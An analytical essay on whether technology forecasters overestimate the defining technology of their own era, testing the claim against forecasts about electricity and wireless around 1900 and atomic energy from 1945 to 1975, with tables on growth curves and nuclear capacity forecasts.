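# Extrapolating the Defining Technology of the Forecaster's Own Era

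## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

People who forecast technology often expect the most conspicuous technology of their day to keep advancing at its present pace and to reshape the decades ahead. Critics of forecasting consider this a recurring mistake. Their standard examples are electricity around 1900, atomic energy after 1945, and speed and spaceflight in the 1960s. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are now suspected of the same mistake.

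In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the highest speed at which people had travelled against the date, from walking through horses and trains to aircraft. His points bent upwards even on graph paper where growth by a constant percentage makes a straight line. He extended the curve and wrongly predicted that vehicles with people aboard would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", a forecast he thought might be too conservative.

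Stine extrapolated, meaning that he extended a past trend into the future on the assumption that it would keep the same shape. A forecast's era technology is the one that was most prominent, and seemed to be advancing fastest, when the forecaster wrote. The era-technology error is to predict that this technology will go further, advance faster or spread to more uses than it did, usually while missing other technologies.

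### Three claims in one

City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, ran a typical version of the criticism in 2018. In its author's telling, amazement at the steam engine and electricity inspired one crop of overblown forecasts, and nuclear energy inspired another, complete with atomic cars and flying cities. This sounds like a single claim, but it contains three, and they need separate tests:

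1. Forecasts of a given period deal mostly with its era technology.
2. Forecasters project that technology further, faster or into more uses than it went.
3. Because of that attention, they miss other technologies that turn out to matter.

The claim about attention can be tested by counting predictions. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world. At least 19 involve nuclear war, aliens appear with the space age, and in 2008 the threat was a black hole from a particle collider. But God is the destroyer in most of them, and Shendruk thinks the list is far from complete. Each era's technology clearly gets into the predictions, but it may not dominate them.

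Testing for overshoot requires outcomes as well as forecasts, because a whole generation can be preoccupied with one technology and still be right about it.

The claim about missed technologies is the hardest to establish because it is causal. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay on forecasts for the year 2000, reports that the forecasters themselves conceded that nobody can predict the timing and nature of basic breakthroughs such as atomic fission. If so, they would have missed the next one whatever they had focused on. Research on technology management offers some support for a causal link. *Failed technology management* (Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) argues that organisations often fix on one technology and then undervalue the alternatives. It cites focus groups on urban flying cars, where some participants pointed out that the automation such vehicles need would probably cure much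 congestion if used in ordinary cars. The paper offers illustrations to support its argument, which concerns developers more than forecasters. Stronger evidence would come from comparing forecasters who were absorbed in their era's technology with those who were not, to see which group missed more.

### Era-technology error or plain optimism

A forecaster who expects too much of every technology will also expect too much of the one that defines their era. General optimism would produce roughly equal error in every field, so evidence for a separate era-technology error would be extra error in the field of that technology.

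By this test Stine is a weaker example than he looks, because he extrapolated more than speed. He also concluded from the curve for life expectancy that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents, and from the curve for energy that a single person would command the output of the Sun by 1981. He wrote that all such curves would go vertical before 2000. He made the same mistake in nearly every area he considered, and nothing in the essay suggests that working on rockets made his forecast for speed any worse.

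A list from 1967 is more informative. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed innovations they considered almost certain by the end of the century. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) found the list surprisingly good on electronics, where it included fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps even pocket telephones. He found it poor on transport, energy and daily life, where it included personal flying platforms, artificial moons to light cities, and human hibernation. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports a similar split, with about 80 per cent of the computing and communications forecasts correct and no other field above 50 per cent.

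Such unequal errors count against general optimism in its simplest form, but they don't obviously favour the era-technology error either. If electronics was the era technology of 1967, Kahn and Wiener should have done badly on electronics, but their forecasts about it were right.

In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, which the LessWrong post *Quote dump for Megamistakes* excerpts at length, Steven Schnaars thought that most forecasts of growth markets were grossly optimistic and that computing was the only industry that consistently met them. If he was right, optimism could still explain the pattern of errors, because forecasters who were equally optimistic about every field would be wrong more often about the fields that advanced more slowly. A fair test would therefore compare how much progress forecasters expected in each field, as well as how often they were wrong.

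### The shapes that growth can take

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. In *Doomsday*, a paper on world population, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) derive three other patterns of growth from one equation. In that equation, a quantity N grows at the rate a × N, where a is the growth per unit of N.

If a is constant, N grows exponentially, by the same percentage each period. If a falls as N rises, because of crowding for instance, N follows an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. If a rises with N, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the percentage rate itself goes up and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, all four start at 1.

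| Period | Linear (adds 1) | Exponential (doubles) | S-curve (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic (infinite at 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 24.4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 56.4 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | infinite |

The hyperbolic column appears to grow the slowest for most of its length. Its first doubling takes four periods, the second takes two, and the third takes one. The doubling time keeps halving, so the values grow without limit within a finite time.

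Von Foerster and his co-authors thought humanity might grow this way because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at surviving. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by only about 7 per cent, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Under their formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before that date. Shendruk gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

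Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The projections still held up fairly well until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. After that they became inaccurate because people chose to have fewer children. A close fit to two millennia of data did not guarantee that the growth pattern would last. The pattern had also changed before. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

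For technology, the more common difficulty is telling an exponential from an S-curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the standard S-curve as

growth rate = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y is the present level, L the ceiling and k the initial rate of growth. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and drops out, which leaves k × y, a plain exponential. In period 3 of the table the S-curve stands at 7.5 and the exponential at 8. With a ceiling of 1,000 in place of 100, the S-curve would stand at 7.9. Measurements with an error of a few per cent could not separate the three. Early data contain plenty of information about k and next to none about L.

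Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that is purely exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would not reveal where the ceiling was.

Fitting an S-curve from the start, as a cautious forecaster might, tends to err in the opposite direction. The fitting procedure usually puts the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level. Forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world oil production on this kind of reasoning, while production kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, also warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias larger. As a remedy, Sandberg and colleagues favour knowledge of what drives the process and what could limit it, which the curve so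 far cannot supply.

### Why a list of famous failures proves little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) calls most arguments on the subject "purely anecdotal". Writers argue that long-range forecasting is feasible by listing a few forecasts that look prescient, or that it is hopeless by listing a few that failed badly, and examples of both are easy to find.

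What goes on the list also depends on what people remember. MacEachern told Gibbs that the fixed date and the talk of a population "squeeze" made the *Doomsday* paper unforgettable. The date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. If *Doomsday* had contained only its population projections, which were fairly accurate for thirty years, few journalists would have written about it in 2026.

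Some collections leave out successful forecasts on purpose. *What we got wrong*, an analysis from the European Union research institute EUISS, blames forecasters for being too close to the present and overestimating current trends. Its author states that it examines only expected things that failed to happen. This is a reasonable way to study how forecasts fail, but it can't show how often they fail, or whether forecasts about the defining technology of their era fail more often than others.

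The verdicts can also become outdated. The same analysis counts machine translation as a failed forecast on the ground that translation will always require a human translator, but millions of people now read machine translations with no translator involved. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces passages in which Schnaars treats AT&T's picture telephone as one of the most stunning failures of high technology. A 1969 study for the company had projected 3 million of them in the United States by 1985. Video calls did become ordinary, decades late and on different devices, so whether the forecast failed depends on when and how strictly one scores it.

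The evidence also depends on how the era's defining technology is chosen. City Journal lists the advances that framed people's thinking by 1974: nuclear energy, solar cells, satellites, the Moon landing, jet travel, transistors, fibre-optic cable, lasers and "thinking machines". A critic looking back from 2000 can choose whichever of these disappointed and so find the error every time. To avoid this, the critic would have to choose by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as each technology's share of press coverage in the year of the forecast.

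A two-by-two table shows the gaps. Its examples treat spaceflight and speed as the defining technology of the 1960s. The editor who reprinted Stine's essay supplied the Moon example.

| | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Era technology | *Look* magazine, January 1960: people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969 | Stine, 1961: near-infinite speed by 1982 |
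| Other technology | Kahn and Wiener, 1967: fax machines and real-time banking by 2000 | Kahn and Wiener, 1967: human hibernation and artificial moons by 2000 |

The usual anecdotes all belong in the top right-hand cell and provide no data for the other three. Suppose someone collects 100 forecasts, 40 about the era technology and 60 about other things, and 30 of the 40 failed. If 45 of the 60 also failed, the failure rate is 75 per cent in both rows and there is no special error to explain. If only 15 of the 60 failed, the rates are 75 and 25 per cent, which supports the critics' claim.

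Even a full table would need to sort failures by direction. Shortly after the first Sputnik satellite in 1957, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt put the first trip to the Moon at about 2000. His forecast concerned the technology of his era and was wrong, but it was far too slow, which is the reverse of the era-technology error. The table also leaves out forecasts that nobody made. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer and, as Kay points out, missed the personal computer. Finding such omissions requires starting from the technologies that later mattered and searching the old forecasts for them.

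Two writers have tried to avoid hand-picking forecasters by using a selection rule unrelated to accuracy. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, took the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu judged the record quite bad, according to the forum summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Such a rule removes the bias of hand-picking, but people can still disagree about samples and scoring.

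### What each kind of evidence can settle

Case histories are the best source on how a forecasting error came about, because they show which trend the forecaster extended and what stopped it. They don't show how often such errors occur, since historians mostly choose cases for how they ended. Counterexamples, in which a fast trend continued as forecast, are also mostly chosen for their outcomes, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. One good counterexample disproves the claim that these forecasts always fail, but not the claim that they usually do.

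Scored collections come closest to filling in the table. They yield a hit rate, which is the share of forecasts judged to have come true, by the stated date if the forecaster gave one. Someone still has to interpret vague wording and decide what the era technology was, and according to the Open Philanthropy review, very few studies allow confident conclusions about what made forecasts accurate. Statistics on technological trends involve no human forecasters. In a hindcast, a researcher gives a method only the data available at some past date and compares its output with what followed. This can show whether extending fast trends is a bad method, but not whether people extend them further than the method would.

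Psychological and social studies bear on the cause, especially on salience, which is how readily something comes to mind and holds attention, whatever its real importance. An experiment can isolate the effect of salience but cannot establish that it spoiled a particular forecast about the year 2000. Economic theory gives a reason why heavy attention to one technology might be right. A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts inventions in the sectors that use it, although recognising one early is a separate problem. The table can include only AI forecasts whose dates have passed, and those with later dates have to be judged by what is driving the trend and what might slow it.

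## Case histories: electricity and wireless in forecasts made around 1900

People in the late nineteenth century already saw electricity as the defining technology of their era. The New York inventor Park Benjamin published the popular book *The Age of Electricity* in 1886. Two years later Holt, in *Development of Electric Railways*, wondered why the general public was so interested in "things electric". In the fifty years before the First World War, people widely expected electricity to transform civilised life, according to the historian Graeme Gooday's *Electrical futures past* (2005).

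Novelists were already imagining electrified futures in the 1880s. In John Macnie's *The Diothas* (1883), homes have electric light and music on demand, machines have replaced servants, and people work three hours a day. In Edward Bellamy's very popular *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes up in 2000 to much the same technology. Macnie, who wrote while electric lighting was struggling commercially, set his story in the 96th century. Bellamy's estimate of a little over a hundred years was far closer for the technology, but his equal wages and nationalised industry did not arrive in the United States. Gooday points out that Bellamy never made clear whether electrification was supposed to cause the social change or follow from it.

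French illustrators drew a similar future. Albert Robida's *The Twentieth Century* (1883) imagined the France of 1952, and an 1890 edition added the subtitle "the electric life". From 1899 Jean-Marc Côté and other artists produced the picture cards known as *En l'an 2000*. One card shows a maid steering an electric floor scrubber, and another shows pupils absorbing their lessons through wires. But many of the cards show flying, including winged firemen and a postman on a flying machine. A card from about 1910 shows a family warming themselves at a lump of radium, which chemists had discovered only in 1898.

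### Watkins's predictions for 2001

The most useful document from the period is John Elfreth Watkins's *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (1900), published in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that December. Watkins asked leading scientists and scholars to forecast their own fields for the coming century. Because the article covers so many fields, readers can compare electricity with everything else. By a rough count, ten of its 28 predictions depend on electricity in some form, which is more than for any other technology but still only about a third of the list.

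| Watkins's electrical prediction | What had happened by about 2000 |
|---|---|
| Central kitchens full of electric stoves, mixers and dishwashers deliver cooked meals | The appliances arrived, but in people's own kitchens |
| Cheap electricity from waterpower replaces coal for heating and cooking | Coal left the home but went on fuelling power stations |
| Newspapers receive colour photographs by telegraph from any distance | Arrived |
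| Electric express trains run at 150 miles an hour | Arrived in Japan and Europe, but not across the United States |
| Electric ships cross the Atlantic in two days | Did not arrive |
| Theatre audiences watch and hear distant events live on a screen | Arrived, mostly as television |
| Wireless telephones reach the whole world without an operator | Arrived |
| People hear grand opera at home by telephone | Arrived, as broadcasting and recordings |
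| Farmers use electric light, heated soil and electric currents to speed up crops | Lights and soil heating arrived, but not currents as a general fertiliser and weedkiller |
| Electric current carries drugs through the skin, and invisible rays show the living organs | Medical imaging arrived, while the drug method stayed marginal |

Five of the ten predictions came true more or less as described, four came true in part, and the one about ships failed. A stricter judge could give the train prediction a lower rating, since Watkins predicted travel from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night.

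The other eighteen did worse. Watkins was right that automobiles would replace horses, and his forecasts of aerial bombing, armoured forts on wheels and long-range submarines were impressive. But he also expected mosquitoes, flies, rats and mice to be nearly exterminated. He forecast peas as large as beets, an alphabet without C, X or Q, and pneumatic tubes carrying shopping to every home. Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900*, a blog post that checks the article line by line, also marks him wrong for thinking that airships would never compete with surface vehicles and ships for passengers or freight.

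Watkins's informants seem to have expected enormous progress in every field, and electricity was the field where it happened. The electrical predictions were among the best in the article, but they should have been the worst if the informants had erred by extrapolating the defining technology of their era.

Watkins predicted how people would use electricity much better than how they would generate it, and he was only partly right about coal. He was right about the home. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* put the share of American homes heated by coal or coke at 55 per cent in 1940 and 0.1 per cent in 2000. But power stations kept burning coal, which produced about half of the country's electricity in both 1920 and 2000, according to Visualizing Energy's *United States electricity history in four charts*. Hydropower supplied 5.7 per cent in 2023.

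### Wireless telegraphy and weather control

William Crookes, a British chemist and president of the Institution of Electrical Engineers, made one of the best electrical forecasts of the period and one of the worst in the same article, *Some Possibilities of Electricity* (1892). He predicted telegraphy without wires, based on recent experiments in which Heinrich Hertz and Oliver Lodge had produced electrical waves far longer than those of light. Crookes expected waves a yard or more long to pass through walls and London fog, so an operator could use them to send Morse code.

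Crookes then listed what inventors still lacked:

- a simpler and more reliable way to generate waves of a chosen length
- a receiver that would respond to some wavelengths and ignore the rest
- a way to aim the waves

Crookes suggested that two friends could keep their messages private by agreeing on a wavelength of fifty yards and using receivers that responded only between forty-five and fifty-five. This is roughly how radio engineers later built tuning. Crookes had also seen a crude version work over short distances some years before. Fahie asked him about these experiments for *A History of Wireless Telegraphy* (1899), which led to a published account of David Hughes's research on electric waves between 1879 and 1886. By November 1892, the Post Office's chief engineer, William Preece, was testing wireless messages at Cardiff, as The Spectator's *A Dreamy View of Mr. Preece's Experiment*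 reported. Guglielmo Marconi received a signal from across the Atlantic in December 1901.

A few pages after the wireless forecast, Crookes proposed that electricians should aim at "nothing less than the control of the weather". They might disperse the electricity of thunderstorms, clear fogs by neutralising their electric charge, and arrange for clouds to come at night so that crops got the sun by day. His only support was some reports of rain-making. He had no working demonstration, did not list the parts that were still missing, and left the problem to the "inspirations of our electrical engineers". He was equally vague about killing crop pests with electricity, though he admitted it was still uncertain whether currents helped or harmed the crops themselves.

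A careful reader in 1892 could have told these two forecasts apart without knowing anything about the twentieth century. The journalist William Stead did something like this when he mocked Crookes's plans for the weather as enough "to take away one's breath".

Park Benjamin's predictions are harder to classify. In an 1890 article, which the *Review of Reviews* summarised as *The Miracles of Electricity*, he correctly forecast electric cooking and welding, wireless telephony, and photographs of events in New York that would form on a plate in San Francisco. He also predicted railway cars travelling at three hundred miles an hour, luminous wallpaper warm enough to heat a room, and doctors diagnosing distant patients from tastes and smells sent by telegraph.

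Sending smells and tastes by wire probably seemed a small step after the telephone, but the physics is different. A microphone turns the pressure of sound into a varying current, and a loudspeaker turns it back. Smell and taste depend on particular molecules, which a wire can't carry. A telegraph for smells would have to identify the molecules at one end and produce them at the other.

### Unlimited power

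The largest claims followed a lecture that Nikola Tesla gave at the Royal Institution in London in February 1892. Ordinary dynamos then produced current that alternated about 80 times a second. Tesla had built one that produced 20,000 alternations a second, and with extra equipment he reached a million or more. At these frequencies, glass tubes containing very little air lit up between two metal plates without any wires attached to the tubes.

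The engineer James Gordon (1892) reasoned in *The Latest Electrical Discovery* that the molecules in an ordinary room carry millions of horsepower, which nobody notices because they move in every direction and their effects cancel out. If electricity could push most of them the same way, "unlimited power" would be available to everyone and most manual labour would become unnecessary. Tesla himself spoke of hooking "our machinery on to the machinery of Nature".

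Gordon argued from precedent. In 1831 Michael Faraday's first induced currents barely moved a needle on the table where Tesla later stood, and by 1892 the same effect lit millions of lamps. The argument fails because the two cases aren't alike. Engineers had made Faraday's effect bigger, whereas Gordon wanted to draw useful work from the random motion of air at a single temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Physicists already knew that law. Gordon did call the idea a dream, and he made his forecast conditional on its coming true.

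Wireless power was a more modest and more reasonable hope. *Electrical Possibilities*, a newspaper article of 1894, predicted that Tesla's currents would eliminate trolley wires and storage batteries. Tesla began building a large transmitting station on Long Island in 1901, but the money ran out and it never went into service. Crookes's essay contains one reason why messages were much easier to send than power. Waves that spread in all directions weaken with the square of the distance. A telegraph receiver can work on a tiny fraction of the transmitted energy, but a tram needs much more, and someone has to pay for the energy that doesn't reach it.

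### Edison's late electric light

Thomas Edison's forecast for electric light was right about nearly everything except the date. In September 1878 he told a reporter that he had solved the problem of small electric lamps. According to the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel*, he would show the public how bright and cheap they were "in a few weeks", after which people would discard gas lighting. He would light all of lower Manhattan with a 500-horsepower engine and wires under the streets. The same wires would run lifts and sewing machines and cook food. The newspaper added that light costing $2.50 to $3 with gas would cost 12 to 15 cents with electricity.

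Gas shares fell sharply, but Edison's lamp didn't work. *New Light on Edison's Light*, a history in Invention & Technology based on the laboratory's records, describes months of failure with glowing platinum wires that flickered, broke or melted despite increasingly clever regulators.

Edison's team also discovered that they needed a lamp with a higher resistance. Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so the same power can travel as a large current at low voltage or a small current at high voltage. Large currents need thick, very expensive copper cables. Doubling the voltage halves the current, but resistance is voltage divided by current, so each lamp then needs four times the resistance. Platinum could provide a high resistance only as long, thin spirals, which kept breaking. In October 1879 the team put a short length of carbonised cotton thread in a very good vacuum and measured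 about a hundred ohms, many times the resistance of platinum. They showed the light to the public on New Year's Eve.

The sceptics were also wrong. In January 1880 the British magazine *The Engineer* openly scorned the news, as its own retrospective, *January 1880*, acknowledges.

Edison still had to build a power station and meters and dig fourteen miles of trenches, in a city whose officials worried about electricity leaking into the streets. His Pearl Street station opened on 4 September 1882, four years after the announcement. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that it had 59 customers and about 400 lamps after a month. Only 8 per cent of American dwellings used electricity in 1907, and 78.7 per cent of occupied homes had electric lights in 1940.

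Edison predicted a "few weeks", but electric service took four years to reach one small district and about half a century to reach most of the country. His forecast was wrong about the date but excellent as a description of how people would eventually light their homes, power their machines and cook. Investors who sold gas shares in 1878 because of the predicted date might reasonably have cared more about the error in timing.

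### Forecasters with something to sell

Edison had obvious reasons to sound confident, and Gooday shows that many others who described the electrical future also stood to profit from it. St George Lane-Fox, who told a London audience in 1882 that electric light would probably cost a twelfth as much as gas, held patents on a rival system. Gordon was a consultant looking for business. A. E. Kennelly, who wrote about the electrical household in 1889, was senior electrician to Edison, whose company needed customers who wanted electricity for more than lighting. Hugo Gernsback founded *Modern Electrics* in 1908 to help sell his radio kits and published stories in it about the gadgets of the future.

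Commercial interest makes the forecasts weaker evidence of what people sincerely expected, but it doesn't seem to have made their content less accurate overall. Kennelly promised burglar alarms, automatic temperature control, synchronised clocks and electric carpet sweepers, and of the devices Gooday mentions, only a little train to carry dishes to the dinner table sounds silly now. He was trying to sell things that his employer might have to supply, whereas Crookes had no comparable product in mind when he wrote about the weather. Commercial interest does seem to have made predictions of dates and prices less accurate, and these are what a customer or investor most wants to hear about.

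Gooday goes further and argues that futurist writing helped bring about the electrical future by encouraging householders to buy. If he is right, the successful forecasts owe something to salesmanship as well as foresight. The effect can't have been very large before the First World War, at least in American homes, since so few had electricity in 1907. Publicity also couldn't make the forecasts of weather control come true.

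### What Wells did differently

H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) has the best reputation of any forecast from these years. Wells offered it as a "sincerely intended forecast" and complained that nearly all writing about the future was fiction. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired US government analyst, reviewed its dozens of predictions a century later and judged about 80 per cent to be at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". Wells foresaw motorways, a continuous urban region from Boston to Washington, and most people travelling in their own road vehicles while heavy freight went by rail.

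Wells opened with a chapter on transport rather than electricity, and followed it with chapters on the spread of cities, social classes, democracy and war. Unlike Watkins, who collected separate marvels, Wells assumed faster travel and worked out where people would then choose to live. *Discovering the Future* (Crabtree, 2008) reconstructs his method partly from a lecture he gave in 1902. Wells thought that large groups were predictable even when individuals were not, much as an insurer can predict the number of deaths in a year without knowing who will die. He also believed in pursuing one assumption strictly, without adding further fantasy.

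The method is sensible, though one book can't show that it produced the result. The score calls for caution too, because a single admirer assigned it and "at least partly right" is a lenient standard. Nine of Watkins's ten electrical predictions also meet that standard. Wells looks clearly better only when the comparison includes Watkins's non-electrical predictions, such as giant peas and letters dropped from the alphabet.

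Wells also erred in an unexpected direction, by underestimating machines. He recognised that the aeroplane had a future but gave it only a footnote. He dismissed submarines, although they were improving quickly at the time and the US Navy was paying for experiments, according to Inverse's *When Submarines Were "Death Traps"*. He also apparently never considered that women would take jobs in numbers close to men's.

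### A mostly correct bet

Both Watkins and Wells considered aircraft, so even aviation, which ought to be the best example, does not show that preoccupation with electricity blinded these forecasters to other technologies. They misjudged the technology, deciding that aircraft would matter mainly in war or not very much. Opinion changed quickly once aeroplanes existed. Sunday Magazine's *Hudson Maxim On "A Coming War Of Aeroplanes"* reprints an article from about 1910 in which Maxim, an inventor, imagined the guests at a 2010 banquet flying in from Chicago and thinking little of it.

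Watkins's 28 predictions include nothing resembling nuclear energy, antibiotics or the computer, and these omissions fit the criticism a little better. But scientists in 1900 had little basis for predicting the first two, whatever they were paying attention to, and the computer, the biggest omission, is itself an electrical machine. People often misjudged how even devices already on sale would be used. Early telephone companies relayed operas and business messages, and few people imagined that the public would want to chat by telephone.

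On this evidence, the forecasters of 1880 to 1914 were mostly right to expect so much from the defining technology of their era. They overestimated particular uses, such as electrified weather, and the promoters among them were very bad at predicting dates. But electricity became a general-purpose technology and went further than most of them imagined, so critics who cite "electricity around 1900" as an example of overblown forecasting have chosen a poor one. Measuring how often such forecasts came true requires larger samples, such as the American predictions from 1890 to 1940 that George Wise scored.

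## Case histories: atomic energy in forecasts made from 1945 to 1975

Atomic energy supports the critics' case much better than electricity does. The bombs of August 1945 made it the most conspicuous technology in the world, and for the next thirty years many people expected it to power far more of the economy than it ever did. Some predicted new uses, such as driving cars, flying aircraft and digging harbours. Others kept to power stations, which already worked, and projected how many the world would have by 2000. The cars and aircraft faced a physical obstacle that engineers already understood. The power-station forecasts were more careful, and their failure is harder to explain.

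### Cars, aircraft and explosives

In 1958 Ford presented the Nucleon, a design for a car with a small reactor at the back. Ford suggested that it might travel 5,000 miles before a service station replaced the reactor's fuel capsule. The company built only a scale model. Its designers assumed that someone else would make reactors and their shielding much lighter.

Nobody built an atomic car, because a reactor's shield doesn't shrink in proportion to its power. Reactors give off neutrons and gamma rays, and each extra layer of shielding blocks the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it. If one layer blocks nine-tenths of the radiation and a power station's reactor needs ten layers, a reactor with a tenth of the power would still need nine. A car needs roughly a ten-thousandth of the station's power, which would save only four layers, and its passengers would sit a few feet from the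 reactor. The shield alone would weigh many tons.

The US Air Force faced the same problem with a bomber, begun in 1946, that was supposed to stay in the air for days without refuelling. In 1948 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a nuclear aircraft would take about 15 years and more than a billion dollars. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground in Idaho. Between 1955 and 1957 a modified B-36 bomber made 47 test flights with a one-megawatt reactor aboard, but its ordinary engines provided all the thrust, and the crew needed a shielded compartment weighing more than ten tons. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. It had lasted 15 years and spent about $1 billion, close to the estimate, without producing a nuclear-powered aircraft. By then long-range missiles and aerial refuelling could do most of the bomber's job, and nobody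 had a good answer to what would happen in a crash.

Nuclear submarines were a success, and the first went to sea in 1955. Water supports a heavy hull, and an engine that needs no air is very useful to a submarine. People who expected more atomic vehicles therefore had a real example to extrapolate from, but it was the vehicle best able to bear a reactor's weight.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started Project Plowshare in 1957 to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to release gas from rock. Kahn and Wiener also included such explosives in their 1967 list. The AEC carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The Sedan test of 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth but spread fallout over several states. A 1963 treaty prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which was an obstacle to plans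 for a canal through Central America. The explosions in the gas fields released some gas, but it was slightly radioactive and there was too little to cover the cost of the explosives. In 1972 the AEC commissioner Clarence Larson, in *Atomic Energy in the United States in 1992*, still listed nuclear explosions among the possible ways to recover more oil and gas. The explosives had worked as physicists predicted, but few people wanted the result, and the programme ended in 1977.

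### "Too cheap to meter"

The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, made the best-known atomic forecast in a 1954 speech to science writers. He thought it reasonable to expect that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. The Atlantic Council (2018), an American think tank, argues that much of this had come true by 2018, which would make the electricity forecast, the one in Strauss's own field, his least accurate.

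People still argue about whether Strauss meant fission or fusion. Existing reactors use fission, which splits heavy atoms, while fusion joins light ones and has yet to supply commercial power. In 1980 a trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that Strauss had been hinting at the AEC's fusion research, which was secret in 1954. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme. A few days after the speech, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect. He almost certainly meant fission,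 though he had told the science writers that he was speaking only for himself.

Power companies disliked Strauss's prediction. According to the NRC history, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The objection was right, because Strauss had in effect treated the small cost of fuel as the whole price of electricity. A reactor uses very little fuel, and that fuel did turn out to be cheap, but customers also have to pay for the reactor, the power lines and the staff.

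### Official forecasts for 2000

Government agencies had staff and data and made more sober forecasts, so their errors are better evidence than a line in a speech. The usual measure is capacity in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.

The 1974 forecasts of the AEC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) come from Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* gives a 1972 AEC forecast. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) reports the lower 1975 figures of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's research. The congressional auditor, GAO, based its figures on existing orders and government expectations from before the Three Mile Island reactor accident of March 1979. The IAEA's 1980 estimate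 comes from Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development*. The outcomes come from the IAEA, which counted 438 plants at the end of 2000, and from the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, which gives the world total for 2025.

| Forecast for 2000 | United States (GW) | World (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 | – |
| IAEA, September 1974, revised | – | 3,600 most likely, 5,300 maximum |
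| AEC, December 1974 | 850–1,400 | 2,450–3,950 |
| ERDA, 1975 | 625 (low case) | – |
| GAO, 1979 | 340 | – |
| IAEA, 1980 | 300–450, with Canada | 1,030–1,650 |
| **Actual, end of 2000** | about 98 | 351 |
| **Actual, end of 2025** | about 97 | 377 |

The IAEA's most likely figure from 1974 was ten times too high, and even the bottom of its 1980 range was nearly three times too high.

The IAEA's forecasters assumed that nuclear growth would slow sharply, as a cautious person would with an S-curve. World capacity was 7.1 GW in 1965, and Goodman and Krymm expected 92 GW by the end of 1975, which is growth of about 29 per cent a year. Another 25 years at that rate would have produced more than 50,000 GW, while the IAEA's 3,600 GW required only about 16 per cent a year. The forecasters still overshot tenfold because they set the ceiling on capacity too high.

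The ceiling came largely from another trend, the growth in electricity use. Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters firmly believed that electricity use in the mature industrial countries would keep growing by 7 to 8 per cent a year until 2000, doubling about every ten years, as it had for decades. In 1968 the engineer Alexander Kusko predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that the world would generate ten times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1967, and eighty times as much by 2030, mostly from nuclear plants. Alfonseca (2017), in *Another failed prediction*, reports that output in 2000 was only 2.5 times that of 1973. The IAEA had expected nuclear plants to make up nearly 40 per cent of a total that was not reached.

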